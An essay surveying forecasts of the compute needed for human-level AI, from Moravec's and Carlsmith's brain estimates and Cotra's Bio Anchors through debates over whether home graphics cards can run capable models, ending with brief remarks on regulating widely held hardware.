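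OpenAI later added older systems and found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account, in which AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Doubling every two years would have brought a 30,000-fold increase over that period. The discrepancy may be partly because people can run a slow machine for longer. OpenAI also considered its older figures accurate only to within a factor of ten.

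Growth that depends on increased spending has a limit. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars and that the world's yearly hardware budget was $1 trillion. If costs rose tenfold a year from $5 million, a single project would need that whole budget in a little over five years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Growth did slow, and GPT-3, the language model with the largest training run of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier pace, the largest run would have taken several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

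### A rate and a total

Moravec's figure for the brain is a rate of computation, so a forecaster has to choose a length of time to compare it with the total computation used in a training run.

OpenAI's calculation for ResNet, another image-recognition network, shows why the total is so large:

- Classifying one image takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds, or 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP.
- Training on an image takes three times as much.
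- The developers used 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 128 times.
- The total is about 10^19 FLOP.

Training therefore takes 460 million times as much computation as classifying one image. A machine just fast enough to classify ten images a second would need about 17 months to train the network.

For the brain, Carey suggested using the length of a childhood. *On AI and Compute* describes his milestone as the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years, or 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. At Moravec's rate of 10^14 operations per second, that comes to 5.7 × 10^22 operations. AlphaGo Zero's training had already used more than twice as many, and it could only play Go. Matching the computation of a childhood doesn't guarantee human-level ability unless the algorithm learns about as well as a brain does.

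### Carlsmith's estimate of the rate

The brain's rate of computation still mattered, because a network that takes more computation to run also takes more to train. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to estimate both the brain's rate and the computation needed for training. Carlsmith (2020) estimated the rate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulting more than 30 experts.

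He looked for a rate that would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software, but not necessarily the lowest such rate. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The builder learns how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), sets out four methods for estimating the rate.

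**The mechanistic method** adds up the computation needed to model signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumed that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Synapses therefore carry 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second in total, which takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to model at 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Computing when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires takes 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which adds up to the same range. Carlsmith thought learning and the brain's other forms of signalling would probably not add much. Bostrom's estimate is at the top of this range mainly because he assumed 100 signals a second at every synapse.

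**The functional method**, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain that programs can imitate. Carlsmith objected that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of 10^9. The scaling factor from retina to brain ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy use or something else. Moravec's figure for the retina then gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, and the neural network figure gives 10^16 to 10^20.

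Carlsmith also scaled up from the visual cortex. A network that classifies ten images a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. He guessed what share of the brain does similar work, and how much more computation it would take to match human vision. His estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He called the guesses "very made-up".

**The limit method** relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if it erased eight. Merkle's ceiling, also based on energy, was over a million times lower because he used the energy that nerve impulses actually consume. Landauer's principle doesn't give a strict ceiling for Carlsmith's question, since the brain's operations may be nothing like FLOP.

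**The communication method** compares how much information brains and computers can move. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain is no better at this than a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' estimate from traversed edges was 100 to 3,000 times higher. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate.

He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. In 2020, ten V100s cost about $100,000 and had a combined peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. On his central estimate, many laboratories could therefore already afford a computer fast enough to run a mind, though not necessarily one with enough memory and communication capacity. He warned that this did not mean such a machine was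 coming soon, because somebody would first have to train it.

### Cotra's six anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his rate to estimate the total compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast when an AI project could afford that much compute. Epoch AI lists her six hypotheses about the amount needed, which she called biological anchors.

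The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It counts the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, which is about 10^9 seconds:

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

GPT-3's training had already used about a third of that. Cotra set her median for this anchor well above the product, at about 10^28. One good reason to go higher is that a baby's brain starts with structure supplied by evolution, while a neural network usually starts with random parameters.

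Three more anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra assumed it would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She extrapolated from how smaller networks learn that it would need about 10^13 training examples. The training compute also depends on the "horizon", which is how long the network must run before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Training takes 10^16 × 10^13 × 1 = 10^29 FLOP with a horizon of one second, and 10^32 FLOP with a horizon of 1,000 seconds.

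The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but a much smaller network, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons.

| Anchor | What determines the training cost | Approximate median in 2020, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
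| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, minutes to days | 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

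To turn these totals into dates, Cotra assumed computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI later measured for graphics cards. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit.

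Her forecast for hardware and spending was very good. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which two doublings would raise to 4 × 10^17 by 2025. A $1 billion training run would then use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26.

The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median from 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

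### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong and that better numbers could not fix it. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

The dialogue opens in 1988 with Moravec predicting "strong AI" for about 2010, when a supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second. Yudkowsky credits him with a nearly perfect hardware forecast and says a machine reached that speed in 2008, although Blue Gene/L was already more than 25 times faster in 2005. In *Mind Children*, however, Moravec predicted only the hardware before 2010, so the book is a poor example of a failed forecast of AI in 2010. The forecast fails if a reader treats the hardware date as the date for AI, and Yudkowsky was attacking that inference.

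His argument has several parts:

- **The date depends on three things.** These are the hardware available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. AI arrives when the rising line of available hardware meets the falling line of required hardware, and forecasters can plot only the first.
- **The brain tells us little about the second line.** Machines will use computation differently from brains, just as they use energy differently. Nobody would predict AI for the year when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts.
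- **Estimates based on a known method are too high.** As an example, he used an old calculation that evolution took about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain. Researchers had since found much cheaper ways to train a network, and he expected them to find more.
- **Better algorithms are more than a discount.** If they only halved the cost every two to three years, the methods of 2006 with 50 times the compute should have matched the AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because nobody in 2006 could get better results by training much deeper networks.
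- **The method might not work at any price.** He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be like. In that case, Cotra's estimate was not even an upper bound.

He also invoked Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median forecast of about 2050.

The comparison with energy is the weakest part of the argument, because more training compute usually makes a neural network more capable, while more electricity does not do the same for a program. So the amount of computation can be informative even if brains and machines use it differently. The point about algorithms is much stronger, since it concerns a number that Cotra had to supply with little evidence.

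Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra was mainly setting a rough upper bound on the date of transformative AI. He argued, as her report had, that by the time people can afford one expensive route to it, somebody may well have found a cheaper one. The bound requires only that the expensive route would work, and Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT probably would, given decades of further improvements. Yudkowsky had noticed that he couldn't easily claim both that Cotra's date was predictably too late and that it wasn't an upper bound. He ended up treating these as separate claims, the first of which came from his own view of AI.

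Karnofsky was also unimpressed by Platt's law, because past forecasts fit it only loosely. After reading the report, his own median forecast for AI was 40 years away, while others who had used the report expected 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast. Yudkowsky read it as predicting AI between 2010 and 2020, and Karnofsky argued that even on that reading it would look impressive if AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, since most people in 1988 thought AI was nowhere close.

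### Where the forecast of 2052 went wrong

By 2026, some of the forecast's assumptions could be checked. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports an analysis by John Crox, who compared them with Epoch AI's data. One measure was "effective compute", which is the compute in the largest training runs multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

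About three-quarters of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI found a threefold gain a year. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a study that found the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. But even the unadjusted trend is only a 1.7-fold gain a year. Algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

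Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The median moved from 2043 in Davidson's original to 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's own anchors gives a similar date. After five years of threefold annual gains, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020, which exceeds her median for the lifetime anchor. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest runs would reach the medium-horizon anchor of 10^34 about five years later, around 2030.

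The mistake was in the growth of knowledge, the input that Yudkowsky had said nobody could plot. But that growth has so far reduced the compute needed much more steadily than he expected, and researchers have managed to measure it, at least in hindsight. No new paradigm has replaced neural networks. He had mentioned "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only part of itself for each token, as a possible improvement, though he doubted it would go anywhere. Developers now use it widely, as in the Qwen model that NVIDIA ran on two linked Sparks. This counts against his guess about that technique but supports his broader claim that people keep finding methods that need less compute.

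AI did not level off soon after GPT-3 either. This only partly tests Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT, because developers have also added new kinds of training and let models compute for longer before they answer. Karnofsky's bet on something close to GPT looks better so far, as does Yudkowsky's view that 2050 was too late.

Cotra's range should still have been wider at the early end, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts of 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, another forecaster, had criticised the model for using single values rather than distributions for its growth rates. The blogger Nostalgebraist had mainly argued that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law, but a criticism added almost in passing, that readers shouldn't put much trust in the number for algorithms, turned out to be more important.

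### A training run on a home computer

The RTX 4090 has a peak of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 83% of Moravec's figure for the brain. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 190,000 years. At 40% utilisation it would take nearly 480,000 years. The card's 24 gigabytes of memory also could not hold a model trained at that scale.

A card would have to be 190,000 times faster, or 17.5 doublings, to finish such a run in one year. At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 2.46 years, cards at the same price would take 43 years to become that fast. A brain running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do as many operations, or 500 of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes.

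So a household can own hardware close to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and still have no prospect of training a leading model on it. It doesn't need to, because once one company has trained a model, others can copy it. Cheaper home hardware lets more people run a model, but how soon the model is first built depends on the budgets of a few large companies.

### Forecasts that start from tasks

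Most forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 base the requirement on the tasks AI systems can do instead of on the brain. Compute is still an input, mainly because AI companies need it for research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected in a compute supplement to its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* that the world's computing power for AI would grow 2.25-fold a year, about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. It then estimated how a leading company would divide its share among training, experiments and running copies of its models.

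The group's later model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model relies on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. The model uses a target time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. In 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts, also drawing on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue, and its dates moved only slightly earlier.

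Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that if time horizons double every 170 days, AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Four years is 8.6 doublings, or a 390-fold increase. A working month is about 167 hours, so the starting time horizon must have been a little under half an hour. The forecast uses the same formula as Moravec's, with hours of human work in place of operations per second.

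The requirement in these forecasts is still a guess, but an error in it shifts the predicted date less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI Futures guessed that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. Going from two weeks to four months takes about three doublings, or roughly 17 months at Redwood's pace. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s spans more than 13 doublings, or 33 years at Epoch AI's rate for graphics cards. However, the doubling time in the newer forecasts comes from only a few years of data. Redwood Research also expected growth in compute to slow near the end of the four years, which would probably lengthen the doubling time.

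Redwood's calculation doesn't use estimates of the brain's computation. Those estimates are more useful for judging how far the computation needed to run an AI could fall. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and people find software about as efficient as the brain, a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s and enough memory could run a human-level mind, however much computation it took to train the first one.

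## 2023 to 2026: what a home computer can run

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on AI safety, put the compute requirement at a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 can run human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be able to run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

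Both figures apply only after researchers have found the algorithm and spent about three years making it more efficient. Byrnes did not say when they would find it. His standard for "human-level" is also high, because it requires an AI to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

### One card for one mind

Byrnes used the brain's own computation as an upper limit, then checked whether the card has enough arithmetic, memory and bandwidth to match it.

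For arithmetic, he started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second at the brain's synapses. He thought 10^14 was a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses, which lowers the top of the range to 10^14 signals per second. He also allowed one FLOP per signal, rather than Carlsmith's upper limit of 100. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, equal to Moravec's figure and a little above the RTX 4090's peak.

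Byrnes expected the true requirement to be much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he admitted that he had no justification for that figure. He reasoned that programmers who understand the brain's learning algorithm would not have to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator.

In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 MHz. In the 1990s, 25 MHz PCs could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a perfectly faithful imitation was later difficult to run on a 3 GHz PC, which has 120 times the clock rate, close to his factor of 100. But the programmers of the less exact imitations could see at once whether a game played properly, and they patched individual games that didn't. Nobody can yet check in the same way which details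 of a neuron a mind doesn't need.

His estimate of memory compares the brain with GPT-3:

- GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he thought would compress to about 100 GB with little loss.
- He guessed that it holds 100 times as much information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person does. A person's share is therefore about 1 GB.
- At least a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores at most about 10 GB.

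As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes explained that the brain has more synapses than this storage seems to require because synapses compute as well as store, so a fact that is used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

The card reads 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it could read all 10 GB 100 times a second. Byrnes thought this was very likely enough for human-speed thinking. People also seem to use only a little of their memory at a time. For example, someone looking at a painting may not think of a related drawing from school until a friend gives them a hint. This couldn't happen if the brain searched all its memories several times a second.

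In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB, after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new figure is four times what the card can hold, and a card with enough memory at the same bandwidth could read it all only ten times a second. Byrnes thought the change made little difference to his conclusion, but his case now depends much more on the claim that most memories are dormant at any moment.

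Byrnes also conceded that he had confused stored information with the capacity to store it. A mind that is still learning may have to keep track of a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all false, in case evidence for one builds up. Someone who only wants to run a finished model can discard the false ones, but Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning while it works. He guessed that these extra records matter for less than 1% of the brain's signals, and left both of his earlier percentages unchanged.

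### Cannell's hundred cards

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, accepted the figure of 10^14 signals per second. He denied that a graphics card could process them at anything like its peak speed:

- A neuron in the cortex connects to at most a tenth of the neurons around it. Graphics cards work best on dense matrices, so a program has to fill in the missing connections with zeros, which turns 10^14 connections into 10^15.
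- The card then processes every connection at every time step, whether or not a signal crosses it. At 100 steps a second, that takes 10^17 operations per second.

This is 1,200 times the RTX 4090's 32-bit peak, or 100 times the 10^15 operations per second that Cannell allowed it at best.

He argued that even if a program could skip the idle connections, memory bandwidth would limit its speed when it runs only one mind, as it does for a language model with a single user. At one byte per signal, the program needs 10^14 bytes per second. Each card supplies 10^12 bytes per second, so one mind needs 100 cards.

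If each synapse needs its own byte, 10^14 synapses would fill 100 terabytes. That would take more than 4,000 cards, since 100 cards hold only 2.4 terabytes. Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, also found memory to be the bottleneck. He estimated that the synapses would take up 68 terabytes and that the brain would need 960 data-centre cards, costing about $24 million.

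Cannell thought that compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would not help, because compact storage usually takes more work to read. For instance, a neural network can encode a three-dimensional scene in very little memory, but it uses all its parameters to compute each point. A larger, indexed store finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses because they save computation.

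Byrnes replied that the brain should then get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He assumed that the brain's language areas use a tenth of 10^14 FLOP/s and take 0.3 seconds per thought, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that the comparable work in GPT-3, one forward and one backward pass, takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, ten times less. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter, the two passes take about 10^12 FLOP, so GPT-3's advantage is only about threefold. Cannell considered the brain and GPT-3 about equal, given the uncertainty. The comparison also depends on a guess about how much work counts as a thought.

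Cannell's better argument is about learning. He estimated that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 needed, and attributed this to the brain being, in effect, a much larger network. Byrnes called the argument coherent but mostly wrong. He thinks people learn quickly because the brain uses a different learning algorithm, which a program could reproduce without copying the brain's circuitry. For example, in one neuron model he cited, about ten neighbouring synapses have to fire together to have an effect. A program could look up that combination in a table instead of doing ten multiplications.

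### The forecasters' median

Most forecasters who have given a number are closer to Cannell. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power an AI with human abilities would need to run at human speed, five years after the first such AI is demonstrated. When Byrnes wrote, the median answer from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which he thought was at least 3,000 times too high.

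Byrnes found that only one forecaster, Aguirre himself, had given a specific argument for such high numbers. Aguirre expected evolution to have brought the brain within a factor of about 100 of Landauer's limit on energy per operation. Byrnes answered that a nerve fibre uses energy just to carry a signal from one place to another, which involves no computation in Landauer's sense.

Byrnes also noticed that the Metaculus criteria are easier to meet than his von Neumann standard. A huge language model might meet them by brute force before anyone finds a better algorithm. The median and Byrnes's estimate could then both be right, because they would describe different machines.

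The median has since moved little, but forecasters disagree widely. The Metaculus page, apparently as of September 2024, showed a median of 1.6 × 10^17 from 122 forecasters. A quarter of the forecast probability lay below 6.8 × 10^14 and a quarter above 4.3 × 10^19, a 63,000-fold difference.

Two experiments would help resolve the dispute, although no experiment can settle it directly until somebody has the algorithm. Researchers could train networks of very different sizes on about as much language as a child hears. If only enormous networks learned well, Cannell would be right that capacity makes up for scarce data. Researchers could then compress a successful network to a few tens of gigabytes and test whether it could still learn new skills. If it could, a home computer might be enough to run it, even if training it took a far larger machine.

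The language models that people already run at home provide weaker evidence. Capable ones would support Byrnes's view that a great deal of ability fits into a small memory, but poor ones wouldn't refute him, since he expects human-level AI to need new ideas.

### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. It first worked out how many parameters fit. For the RTX 4090, in gibibytes (GiB, about 7% larger than gigabytes):

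- The card's 24 GB of memory is 22.4 GiB.
- The supporting software takes about 2 GiB.
- The record of a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB.
- The remaining 13.6 GiB or so holds 27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, a typical size for 4-bit storage.

The same calculation gives about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models within these limits and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

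| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the first two | 6.3 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

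Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, shows the longest lag, which fits that warning. But home models were catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

The size limits are also too high for models that reason at length. These models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, and a record of that length takes about 15 GiB of memory. An RTX 4090 then has room for only about 11 billion parameters, unless the software compresses the record.

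Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer study of home graphics cards up to late October 2026, only studies of open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months on its general capability index since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. The lag was longer on more specialised tests, at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

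Many of these models are far too large for a home computer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as competitive with the best proprietary systems. Even at 4 bits each, its parameters alone would fill the memory of 48 RTX 5090s.

### Tests on longer tasks

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tests whether small models keep to a plan, which benchmarks made of single questions can't show. In each of its 30 tasks, a model has to use simple tools, such as a record search, on a made-up database. The paper tested 16 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The table compares GPT-5 with the best open-weight model overall, Google's Gemma 4 26B.

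| Task | Steps allowed | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Use one tool | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Use one tool's output in another | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| Choose the next step from a result | 6 | 53% | 51% |
| Combine conflicting sources | 8 | 40% | 42% |
| Plan under lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The overall tie slightly overstates how well the smaller model did against GPT-5. All nine of GPT-5's failures in the first row came from one task, in which it paraphrased a passage in words the automatic marker did not recognise. If those answers had counted as correct, GPT-5 would have scored about 63% overall.

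In the last row, an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral passed 16% of the planning tasks, more than GPT-5, though the difference is within the margin of error. All the models were poor at planning, and ten steps are few compared with the hours of work in METR's time horizons. GPT-5 was nine months old when the paper appeared, so a tie with it roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate of the lag. But the tie is weak evidence of how home models would do on a day-long project.

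### Fitting more into the same memory

A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 GB of memory with 16-bit parameters but about 15 GB with 4-bit ones, which fits on an RTX 4090. Developers can repeat this reduction only a few times because there are few bits left to remove.

A model that is still too large for the graphics card can keep some of its parameters in the computer's main memory. In the experiments for *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a compressed model with 32 billion parameters took about 21 GB on a machine whose graphics card had 12 GB. The card and the main processor shared the work, which made long answers disproportionately slow but did not change them.

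In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, often including its worked solutions. This improves what the small model's parameters hold, because the output provides better examples than most human text. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1 model scored 62% with the same number of parameters. Some of that gain probably comes from longer reasoning, which takes more computation per answer. Byrnes's second correction suggests that distillation works because the small model only has to store the right answers, while the large model needs spare capacity to find them.

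Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save arithmetic and bandwidth but no memory, because the next token may need any of the parameters. Epoch AI notes that such models do worse than ordinary ones with the same total number of parameters, so they are a poor choice when memory is the only limit. Their advantage at home is speed. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog, reports 30 to 40 tokens per second on an RTX 4090 from Qwen 3.6 27B, which uses all its parameters for every token, and 100 to 120 from a sister model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. The faster model can do more reasoning in the same time, which can make up for some of its weakness.

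Better data and training methods add to these gains. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) compares Qwen 3.6 27B with a 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the same developer released a few months earlier. The smaller model does better on some coding tests, but the larger one still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that skills fit into a small model more easily than facts do.

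The same progress shows up in prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. For a household, that gain is worth more than new hardware, because performance per dollar takes almost four years to triple at Epoch AI's rate for graphics cards.

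### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Osman, whose company helps people run AI on their own machines, predicted in mid-2026 that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. He meant a smaller, future model, since the card could never hold GLM-5.2 itself.

He relied on the "densing law", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Across 51 open models, the number of parameters needed for a given score on five benchmarks halved every three and a half months. Getting from 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on the card takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months, so his 18 months leave some margin.

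The calculation depends heavily on which parameters are counted. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, so if the law applied to active parameters, a model of that class would already fit. Osman's own history of the field gives a slower pace. He considered Qwen 3.6 27B better than Meta's Llama 3 405B, which was released about 21 months earlier and has 15 times as many parameters. That is a halving of parameter count every 5.4 months, which would delay his date to about spring 2028. The true pace was probably somewhat faster, because he thought the smaller model had surpassed the larger one, not just matched it.

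Epoch AI's lag points to an earlier date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching the score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. GPT-5.4 was therefore out by early March 2026, and with a lag of 6 to 12 months, a home card should match it by about March 2027. But the best model of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to expressing the gap as a single number because this hides which capabilities the open models have.

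In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder predicted when a model as good as Fable 5 would run on an ordinary laptop. He compared frontier models, the best open-weight models and laptop-sized models on the same index, and made separate predictions for machines with different amounts of memory, costing from $1,000 to $5,000. He assumed that laptops would not improve, which makes his dates conservative. However, the dates are for matching Fable 5's benchmark scores, and he expected equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

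By Epoch AI's arithmetic, a 16 GB laptop can hold about 12 billion parameters, ignoring the memory the operating system uses. That is less than a third of what an RTX 5090 can hold. If the densing law continued, the laptop would be only six months behind the card in the capability of the models it could run.

This halving can't continue for long, because facts take up space and no training method can shrink them indefinitely. Three more years of it would fit the abilities of a 40-billion-parameter model into 17 megabytes. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence for a 286, a processor from 1982. Byrnes doubted this, partly because the chip can address only 16 megabytes, which he thought too little to hold the knowledge that human-level work requires.

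### Capable models on untracked hardware

Byrnes wanted to know what one graphics card could run because the answer mattered for regulation. Governments can monitor a few thousand large data centres, but by his account about 130,000 RTX 4090s had already been sold by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. He thought that if one such PC could run human-level AI, only extreme surveillance could control who used it.

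A commenter objected that governments could still delay human-level AI by restricting training, as long as training required a large machine. Byrnes answered that someone would eventually leak the trained model, and that users could then alter its behaviour with far less computation than the original training took. He also suspected that training might come to require little computation. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. If future AI learned as efficiently as people do, 240 gaming PCs could train it in a month, provided the work divided perfectly among them.

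Another objection is that large companies will always have stronger AI than households, and could use it to protect everyone else. Byrnes did not find this reassuring, because an AI that is able to help someone make a deadly virus can do so however much better the best models are. The companies might also fail to use their advantage for defence, just as governments have failed to ban risky virus research.

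In his slides *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, MIT research director Thompson expects capable small models to give developing countries better tools and reduce AI's environmental footprint. If only large models were capable, a few companies or countries would dominate. But he also lists cybercriminals among those who would gain from small models.

Open-weight models can already do some of this harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If Osman is right about GLM-5.2, a home card may be able to do similar work by 2028. Browser makers could send out fixes faster, which would help protect users no matter what hardware the attackers use.

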